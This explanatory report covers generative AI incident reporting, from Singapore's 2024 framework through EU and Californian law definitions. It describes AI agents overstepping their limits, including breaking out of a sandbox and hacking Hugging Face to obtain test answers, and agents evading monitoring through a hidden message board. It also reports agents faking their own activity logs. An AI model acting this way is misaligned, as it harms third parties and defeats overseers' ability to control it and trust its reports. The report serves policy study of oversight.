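# Incident reporting for generative AI, from Singapore's 2024 framework to today's laws

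## What incident reporting is for and how a regime is put together

Incident reporting means disclosing a failure or near miss to someone who can act on it. Airlines, hospitals, nuclear plants and drug makers have done it for decades, but it is new in artificial intelligence. Singapore included it in a national framework in 2024, and the European Union, California and New York have since made it a legal duty for some companies. An incident reporting regime consists of the rules on what people must or may report, the offices that receive the reports, and what those offices do with them.

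An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or could have caused it. Researchers have not agreed on one definition, and laws and databases often use narrower definitions than this one.

Generative AI means models that learn the patterns in their training data and then produce text, images or other media. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (AI Verify Foundation, 2024) uses the term in this sense. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models, and laws usually identify it by the computing power used to train it. An AI agent is a system that uses tools to act over many steps, for example by running code or using websites.

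A developer is an organisation that builds a model or an AI system, and a deployer is one that puts it to use. Often a firm between the two builds a product on somebody else's model. The AI Verify Foundation counts such a firm as a deployer, for simplicity, but under the definition here it is a developer. The difference matters when someone has to decide who should report an incident.

### Why testing before release is not enough

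Developers test their models before release, but tests don't catch every problem, so reports are still needed afterwards. The AI Verify Foundation notes that no software in use today is "completely foolproof", and that AI is no exception. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, give several reasons why tests fall short. Many benchmarks, the standard question sets on which developers score their models, fail to measure what they are meant to measure, because a model can reach a multiple-choice answer by a shortcut. High scores do not reliably predict what happens when people use the model. Nobody can list in advance all the ways people will use it. For example, researchers have got past safety training just by putting a harmful request into the past tense. Models have also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test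 is weaker evidence than it was.

The medical experiment in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of the size of the gap. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK one or two of ten medical scenarios and asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using those same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. Neither exam questions on the same conditions nor trials in which a second model played the patient predicted these failures. Two participants described a brain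 haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, and newer ones may cope better with a vague or terse patient. The experiment is also as much an argument for better tests as for reporting, since Bean and colleagues recommend trials with real users before release. But such trials would have to be very large to catch rare failures. This one collected 1,800 responses from people using models. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would have had less than a 2% chance of appearing in 1,800 of them. After release, it would occur about ten times in every million conversations, and someone would have to notice and report it.

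### One wrong dose, from detection to correction

In an invented case, a hospital runs a chatbot that answers staff questions about medicines. A nurse asks it for the morphine dose for a two-year-old, and it returns the usual adult dose, which is several times too much. The nurse suspects the figure is wrong, checks the hospital's printed drug guide, and gives the right amount, so the child is unharmed.

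In this case, detection depended on one person's suspicion. Developers can also detect incidents automatically. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs as it runs, and slower checks that go over the logs later. A filter that looks for forbidden content would probably miss a wrong number stated politely and confidently. The paper cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automatic monitors caught the rest. It adds that no single organisation sees all the signs of trouble, because they are spread across developers, cloud companies and the firms that build on a model.

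Next, someone has to decide how serious the event is. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) uses a four-level scale from a US military safety standard. A catastrophic failure compromises the whole process, and automated work stops. A critical failure produces materially wrong results, which a person must review before anyone relies on them. Marginal failures, where the output is worse but still usable, go into periodic quality checks, and negligible ones can wait. This scale grades failures by their effect on the work, and an adult dose of morphine for a two-year-old is at least critical. A hospital that grades by harm to the patient will give the nurse's report the same low priority as complaints about slow loading, because the patient was not harmed.

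The next step is notification. The nurse tells the hospital's safety team, the hospital tells the firm that built the chatbot, and that firm may tell the developer of the underlying model. Depending on the law, one of them may also have to tell a regulator. Reports tend to stop after the first step, because people complain to whoever is nearest. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a European Commission poll in which people with faulty consumer products went to the shop or service provider 81% of the time, to the manufacturer 26% of the time and to a government agency 10% of the time. The first notice can be short. For serious AI incidents, Wei and Heim favour a quick initial report, so that officials can respond if they need to, followed by the details once the company has investigated.

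*Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020), the World Health Organization's guidance for hospitals, more or less defines root cause analysis as repeatedly asking why. Suppose a chatbot gives the adult dose for a child. Investigators find that it read from the adult table because an update two weeks earlier had changed how it searched the drug guide, and the new search ignored the patient's age. The firm missed the fault because the test questions it reran after the update were all about adults. Investigators can learn this only if the firm kept its logs and a record of the update. Few hospital investigations get this far. In the guidance's foreword, Liam Donaldson, WHO's patient safety envoy, complains that the cause of an incident is too often "a matter of local opinion", because hospitals have too many reports and too few people to look into them.

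Suppose forty other hospitals run the same chatbot. They need to know about the faulty search, but not the name of the nurse or the ward. That is why the sharing step should send a report beyond the hospital it came from.

Correction is the last step, but temporary measures should come early. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a taxonomy of responses to real AI incidents, separates restrictions on a system's features from limits on where people may use it. The firm could switch off dosing answers for children, or the hospital could take the chatbot off the children's ward. The lasting fix is to repair the search and add questions about children to the tests. Telling the nurses to be more careful is a poor option, since Donaldson notes that new guidelines, one-off training and alerts have been weak remedies in other high-risk fields. He also concedes that health services have become fairly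 good at spotting patterns in their reports but are much worse at turning them into changes. Sidhu and colleagues likewise say that collecting reports of AI incidents does not reduce risk by itself.

### Hazards, near misses and harm events

The faulty search has a different name at each stage. A hazard is a condition of a system that could lead to an incident if circumstances expose it, and the update was a hazard from the day the firm wrote it. Wei and Heim add a stage called a "situation", when a hazard is in an environment where it can do damage. That stage began when the hospital switched the update on. The wrong answer that the nurse caught was a near miss, an incident that could have caused harm but did not. If she had given the dose and the child had stopped breathing, it would have been a harm event.

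If she had given the dose and the child, by luck, had come to no harm, the definition above would still count it as a near miss. WHO's definition would not, because it limits near misses to "an incident that did not reach the patient", and this dose reached the child. Two hospitals using different definitions could therefore count the same events honestly and publish different totals.

A flaw is a hazard in an AI system that someone can find and report before any incident occurs; security specialists call it a vulnerability. The distinction matters because different people find flaws and incidents. The nurse could discover the problem only through an incident, when the chatbot gave a bad answer. An outside researcher testing the chatbot could have found the flaw two weeks earlier, with no patient involved, but could not have used a form that asks for the date of the event and the person affected.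 Wei and Heim therefore think that flaws may need their own reporting channel.

Near misses are worth reporting because there are so many of them. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1% did major harm. Another estimate is that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harm events. Nobody knows whether the proportions are similar for AI, and nobody can currently find out. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses.

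### Learning and accountability

Incident reporting has two main goals, learning and accountability. Learning means changing products and procedures so that the failure does not happen again. Accountability means making whoever was responsible put things right or pay a penalty, which also deters carelessness by other firms. Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries and found that systems built for both goals are rare, because the two tend to require opposite designs.

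If the nurse did give the dose, investigators who want to learn from the mistake need her to write down everything, including that she was at the end of a double shift and skipped the second check. If a disciplinary panel can read the same report, she has a strong reason to leave that out or file nothing. Donaldson warns, "More patients will die since staff will be too fearful to admit mistakes". Companies have the same fear on a larger scale, because reports could expose them to regulators and lawsuits and reveal their weaknesses to competitors. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the law kept their reports out of court proceedings. Stated intentions are weaker evidence than a count of actual reports, but they are consistent with the argument that fear discourages reporting.

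A purely voluntary, non-punitive system, however, depends on the goodwill of the firms with the most to hide. Penalties and publicity seem to change behaviour. Wei and Heim cite research finding that compulsory reporting of data breaches to US state attorneys general cut identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly because firms took more care.

They suggest building separate systems, for instance a voluntary channel for learning and another through which citizens' reports can lead to audits. The conflict may be less absolute than that implies. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) gives the example of European aviation rules, which combine compulsory and voluntary reporting, avoid punishing reporters, and remove identities. Penalties for an event discourage people from reporting it, but a law can keep those penalties light and still penalize hiding the event, which encourages reporting.

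### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim break any reporting system down into seven choices, of which the goal is the first.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning, or accountability |
| Who submits and who receives | Members of the public, users, outside experts, employees, companies or governments submit; a company, a government agency, an industry body or an independent database receives |
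| Type of incident | Safety (harm to people, property or the environment), rights (violations of legal, civil or human rights), or security (an outsider exploits a weakness in the system) |
| How far the risk has materialised | Hazard, situation, near miss, or harm event |
| Enforcement | Voluntary, or compulsory by law |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential (only a few trusted people know who reported), or anonymous (only the reporter knows) |
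| What happens after a report | Sharing with trusted parties, disclosure to the public or those affected, audit, or regulatory action |

A system can take several options in most rows, but a choice in one row can limit the choices in others. Compulsory rules generally cover severe harm events, so a regulator who wanted to hear about the nurse's catch would also need a voluntary channel. If that channel is anonymous, she may feel safer using it, but no investigator can call her back to ask exactly what she typed. Confidential reporting would allow that call, though she would have to trust whoever holds her name. She will probably trust an agency more if it cannot fine anyone, but such an agency is badly placed to hold anyone accountable.

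The framework describes reporting systems. Wei and Heim do not work out which combination of choices would be best for AI, or whether reporting is worth its cost compared with other measures. But the framework is useful for finding gaps in a proposal. Wei and Heim checked 30 academic and policy articles on AI incident reporting against the seven choices, and only three covered them all. Twenty-one did not discuss anonymity, 18 left open whether reporting would be compulsory, and 13 did not specify who would report, who would receive the reports, or both.

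## What Singapore's 2024 framework says about incident reporting

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the AI Verify Foundation wrote Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI*. IMDA is a government agency that promotes and regulates the country's digital industries. The foundation, which the government set up, develops open-source tools for testing AI. Incident reporting is one of the framework's nine dimensions and takes up two of its 35 pages. The other dimensions are accountability, data, trusted development and deployment, testing and assurance, security, content provenance, safety and alignment research, and AI for public good.

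The framework is voluntary, so a company that ignores its two pages on incident reporting breaks no law by doing so. Older laws on data protection, cybersecurity and finance may still require the company to report an incident. *AI Regulation In Singapore And Hong Kong* (2026), a mid-year review by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes Singapore as relying on existing laws and voluntary frameworks, with no comprehensive AI statute.

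### From draft to final text

Singapore published a governance framework for older kinds of AI in 2019 and updated it in 2020. A discussion paper on generative AI followed in June 2023, and a draft of the new framework on 16 January 2024. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, holds a copy of the draft, *Proposed Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024). IMDA and the foundation invited comments on the draft and issued the final version in May 2024. They thank many contributors, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, the US Department of Commerce and Singapore's own Ministry of Health.

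The incident reporting text hardly changed between the draft and the final version. The final version adds that developers should keep monitoring their systems so that they detect malfunctions before users do. The draft mentioned monitoring in its summary but not in its main text on incidents. The final version also adds that, because AI incidents vary widely, the principles for reporting them should fit those of existing reporting regimes. That is sensible, since a single AI failure can also be a data breach or a banking outage. Neither addition specifies what a company should report, or to whom.

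### What the two pages recommend

IMDA and the foundation suggest that AI developers prepare for safety flaws before anything goes wrong, as software companies do. Those companies often invite independent researchers to look for flaws in their products, sometimes for a reward. When a researcher reports one, the company gets time to fix it, typically 90 days, and then publishes it and credits the finder. AI developers would likewise open a channel for reports of safety flaws and allow themselves time to assess, patch and publish, though the framework sets no period for this. It includes credit for researchers but does not mention protecting them from legal action, which might matter more to someone who has broken a company's safeguards.

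Under the framework, organisations need internal processes for reporting incidents, so that the right people hear of them in time to fix them. The text does not specify whether "organisations" means developers or deployers. The chapter on accountability partly addresses this by proposing to divide responsibility according to how much control each party has, as cloud companies and their customers already do for security. In the hospital example, the firm that built the chatbot controlled the faulty search, so it would be responsible for the repair. But only the hospital knew about the wrong dose. Dividing responsibility by control does not settle who has to pass on the news, and a footnote acknowledges that the details "will need to be worked out gradually".

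Some incidents should also be reported to the public and to governments, depending on their impact and how extensively AI was involved. An incident can rate high on one factor and low on the other. The chatbot's wrong dose came entirely from an AI system but hurt nobody. If a patient died after a surgeon's error, and an AI tool had drafted one misleading line in the notes, the impact would be severe but AI's role would be small and hard to establish. The framework does not explain how to weigh the two factors.

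In cybersecurity, companies in the same industry share warnings through trusted bodies called information sharing and analysis centres. IMDA and the foundation propose an equivalent to receive reports of AI incidents, plus reports to the relevant authorities "where required by law". They also ask for proportionate reporting, meaning each country should strike its own balance between comprehensiveness and practicality.

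### What the framework leaves open

IMDA and the foundation call it "key" to define "severe AI incidents" or set a threshold for formal reporting, but they do neither. A footnote points to work on definitions at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The framework names no authority to receive reports and no body to act as the sharing centre. It gives no deadline beyond the word "timely", does not list what a report should contain, and sets no penalty for failing to send one. It also does not mention anonymity, one of Wei and Heim's seven design choices.

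A box on the EU AI Act comes closest to a worked example. According to the box, providers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents within 15 days of becoming aware of them. It also lists the harms that count, from death to serious damage to property or the environment. The box omits the Act's shorter deadlines for deaths and serious disruptions of critical infrastructure, so a company that relied on it could report those incidents late. The example also fits generative AI imperfectly, because a general-purpose chatbot is often not a high-risk system under the Act.

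There are reasons to leave this much open. The framework's closing pages describe it as a first step, with implementation guidelines to follow. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2026) told Parliament in July 2026 that sector-specific guidelines "may not be for compliance at the outset" but give regulators useful feedback for later policy. A threshold set in early 2024 would probably have been written for chatbots and might have suited AI agents badly.

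But regulators get that feedback only if companies report, and companies are unlikely to report much when nobody has told them what to send or where. Companies that do report will each use their own definition of "severe", so their reports will be hard to compare. Regulators would have learned more from a provisional definition with a review date than from no definition.

### Duties that already apply

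A generative AI incident in Singapore can still trigger a legal duty to report under rules written for other purposes, and three of these rules matter most.

| Source of the duty | Who must report | What triggers the duty | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Data Protection Act | The organisation responsible for the data | A data breach that is likely to cause significant harm to the people affected, or that affects at least 500 people | Three calendar days after the organisation concludes that the breach meets either test | Personal Data Protection Commission |
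| Cybersecurity Act and its 2018 regulations | The owner of critical information infrastructure, meaning computer systems that essential services such as power and banking depend on | Unauthorised activity of certain listed kinds that affects those systems | Two hours after the owner becomes aware | Commissioner of Cybersecurity |
| Technology risk notices of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator | Banks and many other financial institutions | A failure of a critical system, or a security breach, with a severe and widespread effect on operations or a material effect on customers | One hour after discovery | MAS |

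The three-day deadline for reporting a data breach starts only after the organisation has assessed the breach. The commission's guidance generally allows 30 days for that assessment, so a report could arrive about a month after the first suspicion. If significant harm is likely, the organisation must usually tell the people affected as well. A firm that processes data for another organisation must alert that client without undue delay. The 2024 framework lacks this kind of rule for passing information along a chain of companies. MAS's rules go further than the others on learning from failure because they also require a root-cause analysis within 14 days.

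None of these triggers depends on whether AI was involved, so they are easy to apply to some AI incidents. AsiaOne's *'Cannot wait for others to tell us'* (2026) describes one at Bee Cheng Hiang, a Singapore food company, where an employee sent emails using an AI-written script that exposed the addresses of more than 95,000 customers. That is far above the threshold of 500, so the scale alone would make such a breach reportable.

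Other cases do not fit existing reporting laws well. Ng Cher Pong, IMDA's chief executive, gave three examples of AI agents going wrong in a speech covered in AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). In one, an agent handling an online sale gave the seller's home address to a buyer and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge. Because the leak affected one person, the company running the agent would have to report it only if it was likely to cause significant harm. In another, an agent exploited a weakness in a gym's booking system to remove somebody from a waiting list. The Cybersecurity Act would not require a report of this intrusion because a gym is not critical infrastructure.

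Ng's remaining example was the most serious. An experimental OpenAI agent reached non-public information in an Australian government system in June 2026. OpenAI discovered the breach in August and alerted the Australian authorities weeks later. If the same thing happened to critical infrastructure in Singapore, the owner would have to report it within two hours of finding out. An owner that had not noticed the breach would have no duty to report it until the developer got in touch, and none of the three sets of rules clearly requires the developer to do so. The Personal Data Protection Act would not help either, because it exempts public agencies.

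The hospital's near miss falls outside all three because no data leaked, nobody broke in, and a hospital is not a bank. Health regulators have their own reporting rules, but these laws generally cover data loss, intrusions and the breakdown of important systems, not an AI system that runs normally and gives a dangerous answer.

### Guidance since 2024

In January 2026 the government released a separate Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. MDDI says that under this framework, organisations should give named people oversight roles, keep humans accountable, and match their controls to an agent's risks and autonomy. In an earlier reply, from May, MDDI (2026) also said that agents should not take high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review, and that organisations should tell users when they are dealing with an agent. These measures are meant to prevent incidents, and the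 ministry's summary does not mention reporting them.

The May reply answered a question from Sylvia Lim, a member of Parliament, who had asked what would turn the agentic framework from a voluntary code into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. The ministry said it would watch how sectors use agents, learn from practice abroad and adjust the framework as necessary. It named no trigger, so the kind of incident that would lead the government to change course is undefined, as is a "severe" incident.

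Security guidance comes a little closer to incident reporting. In another reply from May 2026, on AI-enabled cyber risks, MDDI urged organisations to adopt continuous monitoring, automated detection and "tested incident response", and pointed them to the Cyber Security Agency's 2025 addendum on securing agentic AI. IMDA's guide to testing agents, published on 14 October 2026, has four steps: identify the risks, design tests, analyse the results and logs, and keep monitoring and retesting. It tells testers to examine what an agent did throughout a task, not only the final output. This is good advice for incidents, because someone who looked only at the gym agent's output would have seen a successful booking.

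Finance is getting more guidance than most sectors. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that MAS issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 for all financial institutions, covering all kinds of AI. They call for institutions to set clear accountability, manage risks throughout a system's life, and control risks from other companies' AI. The guidelines take effect a year later, and institutions may phase them in. MAS also plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance it needs for agents, according to Benicia Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026).

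Two other projects would make incidents easier to trace, but neither requires anyone to report them. AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026) describes a system that MAS is developing with banks and AI firms to check an agent's identity and authority before a transaction goes through, and to keep records that auditors can inspect. GovTech, the government's technology agency, is building an internal register of the agents that public bodies use and the officers responsible for them.

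A taskforce that IMDA announced alongside its testing guide is the closest thing to the sharing body that the 2024 framework proposed. It brings together more than 20 leaders and experts from telecommunications, media, cybersecurity and AI, and part of its job is to share intelligence on new methods of attack. But it deals with attacks that use AI, so a company whose own chatbot had failed would have little reason to report the failure to it.

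### The October 2026 review

The Australian breach raised the question of reporting in Singapore's Parliament. On 6 October 2026 Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, said in a written reply that no agency had received a report of a cyberattack on its systems by an unsupervised AI agent. She also said the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI, as CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported. Her first statement is only mildly reassuring, because the Australian authorities had also received no report for weeks.

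The next day Alex Yam, another member, asked whether AI developers must promptly notify the local authorities of incidents. Tan Kiat How, the senior minister of state, replied that Singapore "certainly welcomes" companies that take responsibility and fix problems quickly. In AsiaOne's account, he named no duty to notify. He argued that malicious actors can adapt publicly available models, so Singapore cannot wait for others to announce that they are hacking it. Operators of critical systems, he said, have to defend themselves.

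Tan is right that attackers will not file reports, but Yam had asked about developers. The Australian case involved a known company whose own agent had broken in by accident. A duty to notify would have been useful there, because the company knew about the breach before the government did. A country can have both good defences and a reporting duty, which deal with different failures.

Tan said that existing rules, including incident reporting frameworks, already apply to agents, and that the government is reviewing how to strengthen them for more autonomous systems (Elysia Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*). He gave no timetable or proposed threshold. In September he had also named incident reporting as an area where countries could find common ground (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*),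 and Singapore proposed an international pilot the following month.

Meanwhile, K Shanmugam, the coordinating minister for national security, has made requests directly to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and others, whom he met around a cybersecurity conference in mid-October. AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026) reports that he mainly asked for early warning of incidents and immediate transparency, so that governments know in real time what has happened. That is a much stricter standard than anything in the 2024 framework, but the companies remain free to decline. Shanmugam acknowledged that governments are in a weak position, saying "We are all now dependent on these major tech companies."

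## Which AI events count as reportable

Singapore did not define "severe AI incidents", but other bodies have written definitions. When a definition is part of a law, it can also determine which events a company must report. The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident", and SB 53, a 2025 California law on frontier models, defines a "critical safety incident". Laws in New York and Illinois that take effect in January 2027 use California's definition. Two other well-known definitions, from the OECD and the AI Incident Database, don't require anyone to report incidents. The OECD intends its definition as a global benchmark, while the AI Incident Database uses its own for a public collection of cases that anyone can add to by submission.

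### Four definitions compared

Sidhu and colleagues give the wording of all four. *SB 53* (2025), a bill analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains the Californian terms. The "weights" in the table are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

| Definition | Harms that count | Do near misses count? | Link between the AI and the harm |
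|---|---|---|---|
| OECD: "AI incident" | Harm to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; harm to property, communities or the environment | No | The development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to the harm, "directly or indirectly" |
| AI Incident Database: "AI incident" | Harm to people, property or the environment, even if only alleged | Yes | An AI system is "implicated" |
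| EU AI Act, Article 3(49): "serious incident" | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU-law duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | No | An incident or malfunction of an AI system leads to the harm, "directly or indirectly" |
| California, New York and Illinois: "critical safety incident" | (1) Death or injury after someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights; (2) harm from a catastrophic risk that comes true; (3) death or injury from loss of control of a frontier model | Only in category (4): a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, and this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | The event "results in" or causes the injury; for a catastrophic risk, the developer's activities "materially contribute" |

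California's second and fourth categories depend on the definition of "catastrophic risk", which is a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

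The morphine case illustrates how much the definitions differ. Because the nurse caught the wrong dose, only the AI Incident Database would count the event. If the child had died, the OECD and EU definitions would cover it too, although the EU duty to report also depends on the kind of system or model involved. California's definition would still not cover it, even if the chatbot ran on a frontier model, because nobody stole any weights and giving a wrong answer is not the same as escaping human control. Sixty such deaths would probably not qualify either, because giving a wrong answer about a dose is not one of the three kinds of behaviour.

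California's legislators were targeting catastrophes and reasonably left medical errors to other laws. As a result, "critical safety incident" is a much narrower term than it sounds.

### The choices behind the definitions

California's emphasis on completed harm came late in the drafting. According to the committee's analysis, one of the changes legislators made to meet opposition to the bill narrowed certain categories to events "that actually result in harm". These were presumably the categories on weights and loss of control, since both now require death or injury. As a result, a developer whose model weights have been stolen does not have to report a critical safety incident until someone is injured or killed. By then it may be too late to do much, because the developer cannot recall the copied weights.

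The EU made a similar choice, which fits poorly with its own aims. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning as the first purpose of the reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring. A report of one death can warn of others to come, but a regulator who hears only of completed harms gets no warning before the first death.

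Laws must also define how severe an incident has to be before it is reportable. California mostly uses numbers, which are clear but arbitrary. An earlier version of New York's law set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries instead of 50, and neither figure has an obvious justification. The EU uses the word "serious", which is more flexible but harder to apply. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms vague or undefined, and that companies have criticised this. The draft guidance clarifies the definition a little. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, a breach of fundamental rights would be reportable only if it interfered with those rights significantly and on a large scale. One example is a credit-scoring system that excludes people whose names come from certain regions.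 On this reading, a single applicant losing a loan that way would not be enough.

The words "or indirectly" in the OECD and EU definitions matter because a chatbot cannot give a patient morphine itself. Without them, if a nurse gave a harmful dose on a chatbot's advice, the company could argue that the nurse caused the harm. The EU also requires little proof. Under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, the duty to report arises once the provider has established a causal link or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and after a death, a suspicion is enough. California's categories on weights and loss of control do not mention indirect causes. If a runaway model tricked an engineer into disabling a safety valve, and the valve's failure injured someone, the developer could dispute whether the model had caused the injury.

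The definitions also differ on unreleased models. California's definition covers them fairly clearly. A company counts as a frontier developer as soon as it begins training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, and its report must state whether the incident involved internal use. The EU position is much less clear, as the Hugging Face breach showed.

Finally, Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether the same fault harming people across many deployments of a model is one incident or many. If forty hospitals run the chatbot with the faulty search, a database could record one incident or forty. That would be confusing but harmless, whereas in law the count can decide whether there is a duty to report at all. Because California requires the deaths or damage to arise from "a single incident", a model that caused 60 deaths in 60 separate attacks might never trigger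 that duty. The EU definition has the opposite problem, since each death qualifies by itself and one fault could generate many nearly identical reports. A single report for each fault, with a running count of the people affected, would avoid both problems.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In mid-2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. According to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), a law firm's account based on statements by the two companies involved, OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safety filters to measure the models' full ability. It had confined the agents to a sandbox, a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model.

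The agents got out of the sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for the public. This was a break-out, an event in which an AI agent acts on systems outside the environment it was meant to stay in. Nobody had told the agents to do this. OpenAI believes they inferred that Hugging Face probably held the answers to the test.

Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, summarises a talk on 5 August in which two OpenAI employees described earlier signs of trouble. The agents had been using one of OpenAI's internal systems as a message board to share methods that worked. OpenAI's monitoring missed this for about two months, until an unrelated outage drew attention to it. Staff then cleared the board and closed the weaknesses that had made it possible, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. The San Francisco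 news site Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found the board and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. It also reports that METR, a non-profit that later investigated the breach, found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

The agents spread through several of Hugging Face's internal systems over a weekend. On 16 July the company announced that it had detected and contained an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system, but it did not know whose. The intruder had gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and to some credentials, the passwords and keys that let programs use its services. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, and was still checking whether the intruder had reached any customers' or partners' data. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that the agents were its own, and has said that it learned of the intrusion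 only after Hugging Face's announcement.

Because of the breach, a company that had no part in the test had to secure its systems and replace its credentials. That is real harm, but it looks more like a near miss when compared with the far graver harms in the Californian and European definitions.

### Whether California's law applied

New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force in July, so only California's could have required a report. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, test the breach against California's four categories of reportable incident and quickly rule out three. The category on model weights requires death or bodily injury, and the breach caused neither. Another category covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, but the losses were far too small to qualify. Most people would probably describe the breach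 as a "loss of control", but that category also requires death or injury.

That leaves the category on deception, which requires no injury but has three demanding conditions.

The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena considered it uncertain whether this had happened. The agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, but they may simply have used every means available, and no public evidence showed whether they had tried to hide it. METR's finding about the faked logs, published in late August, makes deception easier to argue. The evidence is still mixed, because Küsters reports from the OpenAI talk that concealment was not the main problem. Some agents apparently recognised in their written reasoning that their actions were illegitimate. OpenAI could read this reasoning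 but had no reliable way to find it among millions of other records.

The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". The breach happened during an evaluation, but that evaluation was designed to elicit hacking inside a closed environment. Arnold and Llerena consider this condition arguably met because, as far as they know, OpenAI had not planned for an attack on a real company.

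The last condition is that the behaviour demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena think is the hardest to satisfy. The breach caused limited financial loss and no injuries, far short of mass casualties. They may be too cautious, since the condition concerns greater risk, not greater damage. The agents carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and evaded the developer's control, which are two of the three kinds of behaviour in the definition of catastrophic risk. But nobody has shown that the same behaviour could plausibly have killed more than 50 people or cost over $1 billion. The law also gives no baseline for judging an increase, so a careful lawyer could have advised OpenAI either way.

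California's officials had fewer doubts. Jonathan Snow is a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports. He told a legislative hearing on 10 August, more than two weeks before METR published its findings, that the breach "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 does not aim to cover every security breach at an AI company. That is true, but it does not settle whether this breach was reportable, because the fourth category concerns models that deceive their developers, and a break-out can involve both deception and a cybersecurity breach.

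Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier and broader bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 but have since called for SB 53 to be stronger. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concluded at the end of November that no break-out had yet clearly met the definition the three states share.

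### Whether the EU's law applied

The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises such models. HSF Kramer points out that this is unusual, because rules on cyber incidents mostly require the victim to report. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI might have had to report rather than Hugging Face.

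None of the four harms in the Act fits the breach well. Nobody died or suffered serious harm to their health. Hugging Face is not obviously critical infrastructure, and any disruption was reversible because the company contained the intrusion. If stolen data and compromised servers count as property, the company did suffer some property harm, but Arnold and Llerena describe the financial loss as limited, which suggests that the harm was not "serious".

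A breach of fundamental rights is harder to rule out, because the protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU and a leak of customers' details could have counted. HSF Kramer left the question open in July because Hugging Face had not finished checking what the agents had reached. But if the AI Office applied the same standard as the draft guidance on high-risk systems, only a large leak would qualify.

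The breach may also fall within the Act because, as Fischer and Presta note, Commission guidelines for developers of general-purpose models treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, also covers them. The Commission's reporting template includes cyberattacks, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. On this view the breach was plainly reportable, but the guidelines are not binding. The Act lists four harms, and a court might decide that the Commission cannot add a fifth through guidance.

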